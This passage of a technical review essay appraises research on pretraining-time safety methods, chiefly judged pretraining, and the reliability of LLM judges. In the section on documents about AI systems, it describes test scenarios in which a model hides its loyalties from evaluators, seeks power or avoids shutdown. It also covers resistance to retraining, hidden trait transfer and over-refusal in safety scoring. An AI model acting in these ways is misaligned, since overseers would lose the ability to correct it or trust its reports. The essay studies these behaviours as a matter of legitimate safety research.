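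O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the findings. They think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, such as how to modify a virus. It works poorly for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, because a model can show these without any specific knowledge. This hypothesis fits most of the results. It would also limit the objection to the kind of safety that Tan and colleagues mostly train for.

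Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models, once trained to refuse medical questions, generalised that training better than an unfiltered model did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection held for knowledge. A model has to recognise a medical question to refuse it, but it doesn't need to know the answer.

The techniques that keep harmful text can also teach a model, to varying degrees, to recover from a bad opening. In the thread about the barking dog, conditional training would mark the call to hurt the animal as bad. If a calmer neighbour replied further down, it would mark that reply as good, and the model would learn that good text can follow bad. But many hostile threads have no such reply. The refusal dialogues of Maini and colleagues always include a good response, but they consist of a request and an answer, so they don't closely resemble a forum thread.

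Tan and colleagues' method can supply a good response to the thread, either as a rewrite or as a rollout that the judge prefers. Training on rewritten suffixes would do much of this without reinforcement learning, but rollouts also let the model train on its own mistakes. If the model tends to start with sensible advice and end with a threat, editing the corpus would not reveal that habit, but a judge could detect it in the rollouts and training could make it less likely. Safety verdicts can check the model's own writing with less compute, since the model can detect the threat and stop. The man with the noisy neighbour would then get an unfinished reply, whereas a model trained on judged rollouts might have referred him to the council.

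## Whether patterns learned in pretraining survive post-training

Tan and colleagues want to teach safety and factuality during pretraining because they doubt that post-training can correct what a model learned earlier. They could be right in three ways. Post-training might fail to remove a pattern, which then shows in the finished model. It might hide the pattern, which then returns when someone fine-tunes the model again or uses it in an unfamiliar way. Or it might work fairly well, but work better on a model that learned some safety earlier. The last possibility matters most in practice, because a developer who pays for pretraining with a judge wants a better finished model.

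### Cognitive biases after a swap of instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, the study that Tan and colleagues cite for their doubt, tests whether a model's cognitive biases come from its pretraining or from its instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both its own instruction dataset and the other's. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, while the choice of base model should matter more if they come from pretraining. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds because chance differences in training also affect the results.

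They measured 32 biases, each by comparing the model's answers to two versions of a prompt. One bias is anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a number just mentioned. In the neutral version, they asked the model what allocation it would choose for some purpose. In the other, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is positive if the model shifts in the direction the bias predicts.

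Each model thus has a list of 32 scores. The researchers grouped the models by base model, by instruction data and at random, and compared how close together the lists in each group were.

| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

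The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for tight, well-separated groups. Grouping by base model fits best. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned by other people. But 0.104 is a low score, and models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models that shared one. The base model therefore influences the biases more than the instruction data does, but is far from determining them. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining text may explain only part of the difference.

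Before fine-tuning, neither OLMo nor T5 clearly showed belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Standard fine-tuning brought the bias out in opposite directions, moving OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most models kept the direction associated with their base model. They conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and that fine-tuning affects how it shows.

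This is decent evidence that ordinary instruction data leaves some pretrained tendencies in place. It is much weaker evidence that post-training can't remove a tendency, because neither dataset was designed to remove one. One contains examples from over 1,000 language tasks, and the other contains dialogues with an assistant. Safety training uses many thousands of examples chosen to change one kind of behaviour. A closer test would train a model against its biases and see whether they persisted.

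### Safety training that fades after the opening

The evidence that post-training hides a pattern is stronger. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model trained this way is very likely to begin with a refusal when it should, but if the response begins differently, the training has much less influence on what follows.

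The DPO loss shows how this can happen. For a dispreferred response $y_l$ of $T$ tokens, the quantity $\Delta_l$ is a sum over the tokens:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

Here $y_{l,t}$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{l,<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The loss depends only on the total. If training lowers $\Delta_l$ to −30 for an unsafe response and leaves $\Delta_w$ at zero, the loss is about 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$. Training could do this by lowering the log-probabilities of the first five tokens by 6 each, or those of 120 tokens by 0.25 each. But a change confined to the first five tokens does nothing to stop an unsafe response that is already under way.

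Models can also lose what they learned in safety training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as easy to undo by fine-tuning on harmless data. Such fine-tuning undid one of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cite work by Ji and colleagues on "alignment elasticity", a model's tendency to resist further training and revert to behaviour it learned in pretraining.

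These findings are about standard post-training, and better methods may reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that changes the curriculum, or how the model progresses through its training examples. The study measured how strongly each method suppressed the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the new curriculum. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has typically faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the new curriculum and 3.3 with standard DPO. The new curriculum also made the models more robust to attacks that get past the opening of a response. However, an effect that reaches deep into a response could still wear off under later fine-tuning.

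A post-trained model may also detect harm in its own response without stopping. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the response gets longer. When researchers insert, partway through a response, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the signal is much stronger at those tokens than at the tokens of the response itself. If the model already has the information it needs to stop, a developer might be able to use it without changing pretraining.

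Self-Improving Pretraining uses the same DPO loss, so it could produce shallow changes too. However, it cuts documents in many places, so a continuation may begin in the middle of an argument or a threat. Even if training mostly changed the first few tokens after each cut, the model would learn to turn away from harm at many points in a text. This is an advantage over training only on complete answers, but a developer could also get it in post-training by building pairs of responses that start midway through an answer.

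### Starting early, late or not at all

Sam and colleagues tested whether safety interventions during pretraining still help after later training, and when they should begin. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the rewrites, refusals and warning tags that Maini and colleagues had developed. The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never, and until they began the models trained only on safe text. The model that never received them therefore trained only on filtered text, and no model in the experiment trained on ordinary unfiltered text.

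The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. They generated text both by ordinary sampling from the model's more likely tokens and with SafeBeam, Maini and colleagues' method of searching for drafts that are unlikely to lead to a warning tag.

| Stage of testing | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, SafeBeam |
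|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |

The differences in safety were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning. Every model had by then gone through the same two rounds of further training, so these differences came from pretraining. This supports intervening before post-training. For ordinary sampling, though, the best time to start the intervention was after pretraining had already begun. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, because safety lessons can then attach to concepts it already has, but they leave this for others to test.

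SafeBeam relies on how well the model can predict the warning tag, and a model that sees the tags from the start gets more practice at predicting them. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations also separated safe from unsafe text best when the interventions had started early, especially with tags. But the models with the clearest separation were not the safest under ordinary sampling, which again suggests that a model can recognise harm without avoiding it.

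A model that starts on the safety material earlier also sees more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reasonably reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of material. But the variation they report for ordinary sampling comes from five rounds of generating text, not from repeated pretraining, so a small difference between starting at 20% and at 60% could be due to chance. Timing also made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted an automated search for jailbreaks under ordinary sampling, although with SafeBeam the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted it best.

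The early interventions did not reduce general ability. Across seven tests, the model that received them from the start averaged 37.2%, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the first model scored 12.7% and the second 6.0%. Rewriting harmful documents may preserve facts that would be lost by deleting them, though Sam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the synthetic text.

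Tan and colleagues' main results come from continued pretraining, which starts later than the latest starting point in this experiment and is much shorter. At 256 prefixes per step for 2,000 steps, it covers 512,000 prefixes, and the preferred continuations contain at most about 66 million tokens. The models that started at 60% still had 240 billion tokens of training left. Such short judged training could have a weaker or less durable effect, or it could compensate by training on exactly the behaviour the judge rewards.

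### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

A short, late intervention did work in experiments by Tice and colleagues, who tested whether a model that reads about AI systems behaving badly becomes more likely to behave badly itself. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They used the ordinary text for one version and filtered out most discussion of AI for another. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

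The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's present values while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers generated the synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions based on articles. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect generalises.

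| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones, and it also reduced them on the textbook questions. All four models then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples.

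A gap of 25 points after identical post-training is the most direct evidence so far that changes to pretraining can improve a post-trained model. But the safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about toxic text and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed much of the gap. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch. They did not try reinforcement learning or post-training focused on reasoning. In the test, the model only picked one of two written options, which doesn't show what it would do in a long task with real tools.

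The benefit did not depend on starting early. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples throughout pretraining and mid-training, the post-trained model made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time. It did so 15.2% of the time when they added the examples only in the last 1% of training on raw text, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Korbak and colleagues had found a larger advantage for an early start, but with labels and much smaller models. With a late start, revisions would take less compute, and the developer would still have an ordinary base model for other products. Late insertion also reduced general ability slightly less. The average on seven tests fell from 49% to 47% with late insertion and to 45% with insertion throughout.

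Before post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did worse than the ordinary model on the article questions, at 51% against 45%. Surprisingly, it did better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect that exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues gave the same explanation for their models trained on 4chan posts.

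Tice et al. and Sam et al. both used ordinary next-token prediction on changed text. Their results support the general idea of acting before post-training, but provide no evidence that the effects of judged rollouts would last as well or better. If anything, they strengthen the case for training on changed text, which takes less compute.

### Thoughts inserted during mid-training

Tan and colleagues do report a benefit that lasts through post-training, but it concerns reasoning. In their method, which they call thinking mid-training, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B inserts short thoughts into web and mathematical text where a step is missing. In the sentence about the train that leaves at 14:10, the thought might be the addition that gives the arrival time. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, then trains on the expanded text with the ordinary next-token loss, so it learns both the original words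 and the thoughts.

In the next phase, the smaller model receives a prefix, writes its own thought, and then predicts the suffix. Reinforcement learning uses a matching reward much like the one in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. GPT-OSS-120B compares the predicted suffix with the original and gives 1 if they match well enough and 0 otherwise. Tan and colleagues reject this kind of reward for safety training, but matching the original is usually a sensible goal when the text is a train timetable or a proof.

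After mid-training, the researchers post-trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 mathematics questions whose answers a program could check. They tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Mid-training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0475 | 0.1197 |
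| Raw text | 0.0999 | 0.1645 |
| Text with thoughts | 0.2221 | 0.3480 |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 0.3390 | 0.3837 |

The full method more than triples the score of the model that went straight to post-training, and most of that gain comes from the inserted thoughts. Their advantage over raw text grew during post-training, from 0.12 to 0.18. The advantage from the judged phase shrank from 0.12 to 0.04, so post-training alone closed about 70% of that gap.

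The model without any mid-training was a weak baseline. It got almost no mathematics problems right at the start, so reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reward. It also hadn't first been fine-tuned on example answers, a step many developers would include. The thoughts came from a model about 15 times as large, and a developer could use that model to write worked solutions for post-training, which might produce some of the same gain.

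Qwen3-8B-Base, a stronger starting model, benefited much less. Its five scores average 0.590 before mid-training and 0.595 after the full method (Tan and colleagues report averages of 0.3572 and 0.3660, which don't match their individual scores). Training on the text with thoughts lowered its performance, and the judged phase then raised it to slightly above its starting level. These scores were measured before post-training, so they don't show whether Qwen would have gained more afterward.

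### The missing comparison for safety and factuality

In their main text, Tan and colleagues report no similar experiment for safety or factuality. They test the safety and factuality models straight after judged pretraining and compare them with other models that have had no post-training. The average safety score rises from 76.9 to 91.1 in continued pretraining, but a company would normally post-train a model before releasing it, and these tests don't show how much of that difference would remain.

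Tan and colleagues could test this by giving the ordinary model and the judged model the same post-training and testing both again. If the ordinary model then scored 97 and the judged model 98, judged pretraining would have gained one point, probably too little to justify using it. Scores of 92 and 98 would make a much stronger case for it. We can't tell from the present scores which outcome is more likely. In the reasoning experiments, post-training widened one advantage and shrank another, and in the experiments with misaligned AI documents and 4chan posts it reversed the order of the models.

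For factuality, much would depend on what the post-training rewarded. Training for the usual tests could teach the judged model to guess again. A reward like the one Chen, Asai and colleagues used might instead make an ordinary model so much more careful that the judged model kept little advantage. The caution the models learned while continuing documents also may not carry over fully to answering a user's questions.

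A fair comparison would also give both models the same amount of computation, since a developer could spend the computation used for rollouts and judgments on post-training instead. The most informative baseline would be an ordinary pretrained model that is instruction-tuned and then trained with the same judge and the same number of rollouts. If the model judged during pretraining still did better, the benefit would have to come from the earlier timing. Otherwise, the benefit would be due to the judge itself, and developers could use the judge in post-training, when revising its rules takes less computation.

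Testing right after post-training might still miss a real benefit. After safety training, large differences between Maini and colleagues' models reappeared only when the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics. Tan and colleagues' models would need similar harmless fine-tuning before the final test, since many companies fine-tune the open models they adopt.

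## Whether the judge can be trusted

Even a fair comparison would depend on the judges, because language models both supervise the training and grade most of the trained model's output. If the supervisor and the grader both wrongly rate smooth prose as factual, training will make the model write more smoothly and raise its factuality score, even if it is no more accurate.

### Training the judge and the rewriter

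Tan and colleagues use two judges. For the quality and factuality runs, they prompt GPT-OSS-120B without training it further. For the safety runs, they train a smaller judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which requires examples with known answers.

The training data for the quality task pairs real passages from SlimPajama, a filtered web corpus, with close copies that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was told to write with some factual errors or unsafe content. The original counts as the better text in every pair, and each pair appears in both orders. The task has 75,432 training examples.

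For safety, the same 70-billion-parameter model judged passages from RedPajama, the less filtered corpus that SlimPajama was derived from. It judged each passage eight times, and Tan and colleagues kept only the passages that got the same verdict every time. That left 3,192 training examples.

They then trained the small judge on both tasks at once with GRPO. For each example, the judge wrote 16 judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. A judgment received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. Nobody had to write sample reasoning, because training with this reward reinforces whatever reasoning leads to the right verdict.

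Models without such training did poorly on the quality task. The table shows their lowest and highest accuracy across seven kinds of text. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Untrained judge | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 (books) | 55.9 (Wikipedia) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.2 (Stack Exchange) | 63.5 (Wikipedia) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 66.0 (Stack Exchange) | 84.8 (Wikipedia) |
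| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.0 (Stack Exchange) | 86.0 (Wikipedia) |

The judges' main fault was favouring passages that seemed complete over passages that fitted the context. This matters because a 128-token suffix often stops mid-sentence, while a chat model's altered copy may well end with a complete sentence. After 500 training steps, the small judge scored above 90% on held-out examples of both tasks.

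That is better than the 70-billion-parameter model did on corruptions it had generated itself. The small judge may have learned to detect errors in general, or it may have learned how one model corrupts text. The held-out examples can't distinguish these explanations, because they came from the same process as the training examples. They also differ from the texts the judge has to rank in pretraining. Text from a 1.4-billion-parameter model tends to repeat itself and become less coherent as it goes on, unlike a good passage with one altered date.

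The safety labels have a different weakness, which is that the larger model can give the same wrong verdict eight times. Tan and colleagues kept only unanimous verdicts, which removed the borderline cases but would not remove these errors. If the larger model labels frank medical advice unsafe, the small judge learns to do the same. The small judge's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with the larger model on cases where the larger model's verdicts were unanimous. During the safety run, the small judge evaluates each rollout five times, which reduces random errors but not errors it makes every time.

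The rewriter also started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused to rewrite unsafe text until Tan and colleagues trained it. For an original suffix $x$ and a rewrite $\hat{x}$, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is safe and } \hat{x} = x \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is safe and } \hat{x} \neq x \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J_{\text{qual}}(\hat{x}, x) + J_{\text{safe}}(\hat{x})\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

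where $J_{\text{qual}}$ is the small judge's average verdict on whether the rewrite is better than the original, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ is its average verdict on the rewrite's safety. By the end, rewrites of safe passages shared about 98% of their tokens with the originals. For unsafe passages the overlap was about 63%.

The rewriter is prompted to correct false statements, but the reward discourages this whenever the passage is safe. If a harmless biography gives the wrong year of birth, copying the error gets a reward of 1 and correcting it gets 0. For unsafe passages, the rewriter learns to satisfy the judge, so a rewrite containing a threat that the judge fails to recognise can get the full safety reward. The same judge may later pick a similar rewrite as training text for the policy model.

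### The wording of the prompts

The safety judge gets neither the prefix nor a definition of "safe". If a continuation repeats a racist slogan that the next paragraph condemns, the judge has to decide whether the continuation is safe using whatever idea of safety it learned in its own post-training.

Tan and colleagues used the same wording to label the judge's training examples, select test documents with unsafe openings, judge rollouts and grade the finished models. Using several different models gives some protection against the quirks of any one of them, but less against a misreading that the wording encourages.

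The choice of documents further narrows the meaning of "unsafe". The filter code for the unsafe documents accepts a page only if its site is on a blocklist and the page contains at least five words from a list of curse words. A politely written guide to poisoning someone would probably not pass. The safety results therefore mainly cover the kind of text found on crude or adult websites, though the final tests include other kinds of prompts.

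For factuality, Tan and colleagues tried five prompts that give the judge the original suffix as a reference, and four that don't. With the strictest reference prompt, the judge must check whether the continuation follows logically from the text. With the most lenient, version 5, it should lean towards "no hallucination" when unsure. The team chose version 4, which has the judge ignore style and odd storytelling, because they found the first two versions too strict and version 5 possibly too lenient.

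A judge's hallucination rate depends heavily on the wording of its prompt, so the rate means little without the prompt. On up to 200 model-written continuations, GPT-OSS-120B flagged a definite hallucination in 93% with version 1 of the prompt, 55% with version 4 and 43% with version 5.

The level also affects training. If 93% of rollouts receive the lowest score and the verdicts are independent, all 16 rollouts will receive it in about a third of pools. The factuality score can't help choose between rollouts in those pools. With version 4, such pools would almost never occur.

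### Three judges on the same human text

Tan and colleagues also had three models judge the original SlimPajama suffixes without a reference. The first three columns of figures show the verdicts under version 4 of that prompt. The last two show verdicts converted to average scores on the training scale, where 1 means no hallucination.

| Judge | Definite (%) | Possible (%) | None (%) | Average score, original text | Average score, model's text |
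|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 30.0 | 68.0 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.0 | 27.0 | 50.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Llama 70B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

GPT-OSS-120B flagged definite hallucinations in about ten times as many original passages as GPT-4o did, and the Llama model flagged none. Some of the passages may contain falsehoods, since they come from the web. But when Tan and colleagues annotated examples by hand, GPT-4o tended to give the best verdicts, which suggests GPT-OSS-120B is too strict.

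This complicates the factuality run, in which GPT-OSS-120B has to treat the original suffix as accurate. If its verdicts without a reference are right, about a fifth of the references contain a clear falsehood, and it may penalise rollouts for contradicting those falsehoods. If the verdicts are wrong, it sometimes flags nonexistent errors, and it may do the same with rollouts.

A harsh judge can still be useful, because training depends on which rollout scores higher. Human text is presumably more accurate than a small model's continuations, so a good judge should score it much higher. The gap is 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.25 for the Llama model. GPT-OSS-120B is harsher than the Llama model but, by this rough measure, barely better at telling the two kinds of text apart, at least without a reference.

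Tan and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because it agreed with GPT-4o more often than the Llama model did on the kind of text the judge scores in training. On model-written continuations judged with a reference, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same label as GPT-4o 73% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the Llama model. On original suffixes, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with GPT-4o 55% of the time and the Llama model 71%. GPT-OSS-120B was still a reasonable choice, because the judge in the factuality run scores only model-written continuations, and always with a reference.

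The overall agreement was 73%, but it ranged from 57% to 95% across the five prompts. The 95% probably comes from the strictest prompt, under which both models labelled more than 93% of continuations as definite hallucinations. Two judges assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 88% of the time.

### The same model as trainer and grader

GPT-OSS-120B graded all the text that the trained models generated for the main tests, and it had also supervised the quality run with the same quality prompt. The trained model won 86.3% of comparisons with the original 1.4-billion-parameter model, but it could have done so by writing better or by learning to produce text that GPT-OSS-120B rates highly.

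An experiment with eight rollouts per prefix helps separate these possibilities. Tan and colleagues trained one model for quality with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and another with the small Llama judge.

| Training judge | Win rate, graded by GPT-OSS-120B | Less repetition, graded by GPT-OSS-120B | Standard tests without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| Trained Llama judge, 8B | 72.1 | 72.7 | 49.6 |
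| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.3 | 86.8 | 51.1 |

The model trained with the Llama judge still won 72.1% of its comparisons, so much of the improvement appears even when the training judge and the grader are different models. The additional 12 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge could come from better judging or from a closer match to the grader's preferences. Training with GPT-OSS-120B also gives higher scores on the standard tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions about reasoning and general knowledge, but only by 1.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B is probably the better judge, but by less than the win rates suggest.

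The factuality scores are another sign that the model didn't simply learn how to get high grades from GPT-OSS-120B. After the quality run, the average score on the factuality tests was 43.6, barely above the original model's 42.3. A general trick for getting high grades would probably have raised the factuality score along with the quality score.

In the factuality run, GPT-OSS-120B was again both judge and grader. The score on held-out web pages, where the judge and grader also used the same prompt, rose from 36.6 to 63.5. The best check on this gain is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice form needs no judge, because the score depends only on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The share of questions on which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability rose from 22.4% to 27.7%. On a version with several true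 answers, the share of probability on true answers rose from 35.9% to 42.5%.

These gains are modest, but a shared judge can't explain them. The smaller gain on TruthfulQA doesn't show that the larger one is inflated, because a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how a model writes freely.

The safety result is more independent, since the small Llama judge supplied the rewards in training and GPT-OSS-120B did the grading. But Tan and colleagues grade only whether the output is safe, so needless refusals don't lower the score. This is true even for the test prompts from XSTest, which are harmless requests that look dangerous, meant to catch models that refuse too readily. A model that wrote only meaningless text scored 99.5 for safety.

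In a later experiment, Tan and colleagues tested how far the two judges agree. They generated eight continuations for each test prompt, had each judge pick the safest, and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the picks.

| Model | Average of all eight (% safe) | Picked by the Llama judge | Picked by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 90.2 | 94.3 |
| After judged pretraining, 16 rollouts | 94.4 | 96.8 | 99.4 |

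The Llama judge's picks achieved 73% of the improvement that GPT-OSS-120B's picks did for the original model, but only 48% after training. On XSTest's harmful requests, where the trained model still did badly, the figure fell from 77% to 55%. We would expect this if training had removed much of the harm that the Llama judge recognises but less of the harm that it misses. In that case, continuing with the same judge would bring less and less improvement.

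These percentages come from small differences, and the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is somewhat inconsistent. On ToxiGen, it gave the original model's continuations a score of 86.8 when it had picked them itself and 89.0 when the Llama judge had picked them.

### Whether the gains are distillation

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, usually by training on the larger model's text or probabilities. If judged pretraining were just a compute-heavy form of distillation, a developer could skip the rollouts and have the large model write the training text. Tan and colleagues say their results aren't a distillation effect caused by the size of the judge. As evidence, they point out that their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained for safety and quality, outscores Llama-3.1-8B Base by 91.1 to 71.0 on safety and 73.6 to 66.1 on quality.

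This comparison is inconclusive because the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B Base, never acted as a judge. Unlike the judges, it has had no post-training, and it was slightly less safe than even the original small model, which scored 76.9. A student that had copied a safe teacher would also beat it on safety.

The factuality scores show another problem with the 8-billion-parameter baseline. In the HaluEval and FActScore tests, GPT-OSS-120B compares each model's text with the original small model's text.

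| Test | Original 1.4B model | Llama-3.1-8B Base | 1.4B model trained for factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 42.3 | 26.3 | 57.6 |
| Held-out web pages | 36.6 | 32.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore | 50.0 | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 50.1 | 8.3 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, summarisation | 50.0 | 14.9 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | 22.4 | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | 35.9 | 44.2 | 42.5 |

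The trained small model scores much higher on average, but the larger model is slightly ahead on FActScore and both versions of TruthfulQA, and its average is low mainly because of HaluEval. The larger model probably isn't that much worse at giving factual answers, since it scores 66.4 on MMLU and the small model scores 26.4. The form of its answers may be lowering its score. For example, a base model that answers a question correctly and then keeps writing gives the grader more statements to penalize.

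Training the small model directly on text from a larger one would be a more useful test, and the rewrites provide a limited version of it. In continued pretraining, ordinary next-token training on rewrites raised the safety score to 86.5, compared with 91.1 for the full method. When Tan and colleagues trained from scratch, the score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining, 96.7 with rewrites alone, and 97.5 with the best method using the judge. Imitation could therefore produce most of the safety gain.

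Training on rewrites did not reproduce the quality gain. In continued pretraining, the model trained on rewrites won 52.7% of comparisons on ordinary text, while the model trained with the judge won 73.6%. However, the rewriter had learned to copy safe passages, so a model could learn little from its output about writing them better. A stronger test would be to have GPT-OSS-120B write all the continuations and train a small model on them.

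In the main runs, the judge only picks the best and worst of 16 rollouts for each prefix. The policy model never sees text written by the judge, so this is not distillation in the sense of imitating text. Each pick conveys at most $\log_2(16 \times 15)$, or about 7.9 bits, so the 512,000 prefixes of a full run convey at most about half a megabyte. That is far too little to pass on what a large model knows, but plenty to pass on its preferences. The method is meant to pass on some of these preferences, and the concern is that it will also pass on others.

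### A preference for familiar text

Many language models overrate their own writing when they act as judges. *UDA* (2025) compared several judges on the same answers and found that, relative to the other judges, some underrated their own answers by as much as 38% while others overrated theirs by up to 90%. A high self-rating can be partly deserved, since a strong model may give better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures the bias against independent judgments of each answer's quality.

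A judge's bias toward its own answers can extend to related models. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even underrated its own answers. This is mildly reassuring for the safety runs, where the judge and the policy are both Llama models.

The policy model wrote all 16 rollouts in a pool, so the judge can't favour one author over another, but it can still favour a certain kind of text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that connect self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. A judge with this bias would favour the rollouts that sound most like its own writing, and over many steps the policy model would come to write more like the judge.

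Selecting the best and worst rollouts from a large pool amplifies a slight bias in the judge. Suppose 16 rollouts are equally good, half of them use a chatty tone, and the judge picks the chatty one in 55% of mixed pairs. If the verdicts are otherwise random, the rollout with the most wins will be chatty roughly two times in three, and the one with the fewest will be plain about as often. Real differences in quality would weaken this effect, but the bias acts in the same direction at every step.

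Authorship matters again when the pool mixes texts from different sources. *Preference Leakage (2025)* found that, for most pairs of models, a judge favours a student trained on the judge's own text, and that the bias is worse for smaller students. It suggests that small students may learn mainly surface features such as format. Tan and colleagues' rewriter and safety judge both come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the judge could favour rewrites for reasons unrelated to safety, and then favour rollouts that resemble them. GPT-OSS-120B does the final grading, which should keep most of this favouritism out of the reported safety scores but doesn't prevent it from affecting the model during training.

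### Traits that pass through scores

Someone looking for the biases described so far can see them in the text. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment, they gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the trait too. The effect occurs most reliably when teacher and student derive from the same model, although later work found some transfer between different models when the teacher's text covers a broad range of subjects.

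Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank training, which fine-tunes a model by training only small added matrices. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect with low-rank training but not when all the weights could change. Pretraining normally changes all the weights, which would make the effect less likely there.

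In all these experiments the student trains on the teacher's text, whereas Tan and colleagues' policy model mostly learns from its own text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) is closer to their setup because its students learn from their own samples. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a comparison student did. But the teacher supplied its token probabilities, which carry much more information than a judge's verdict.

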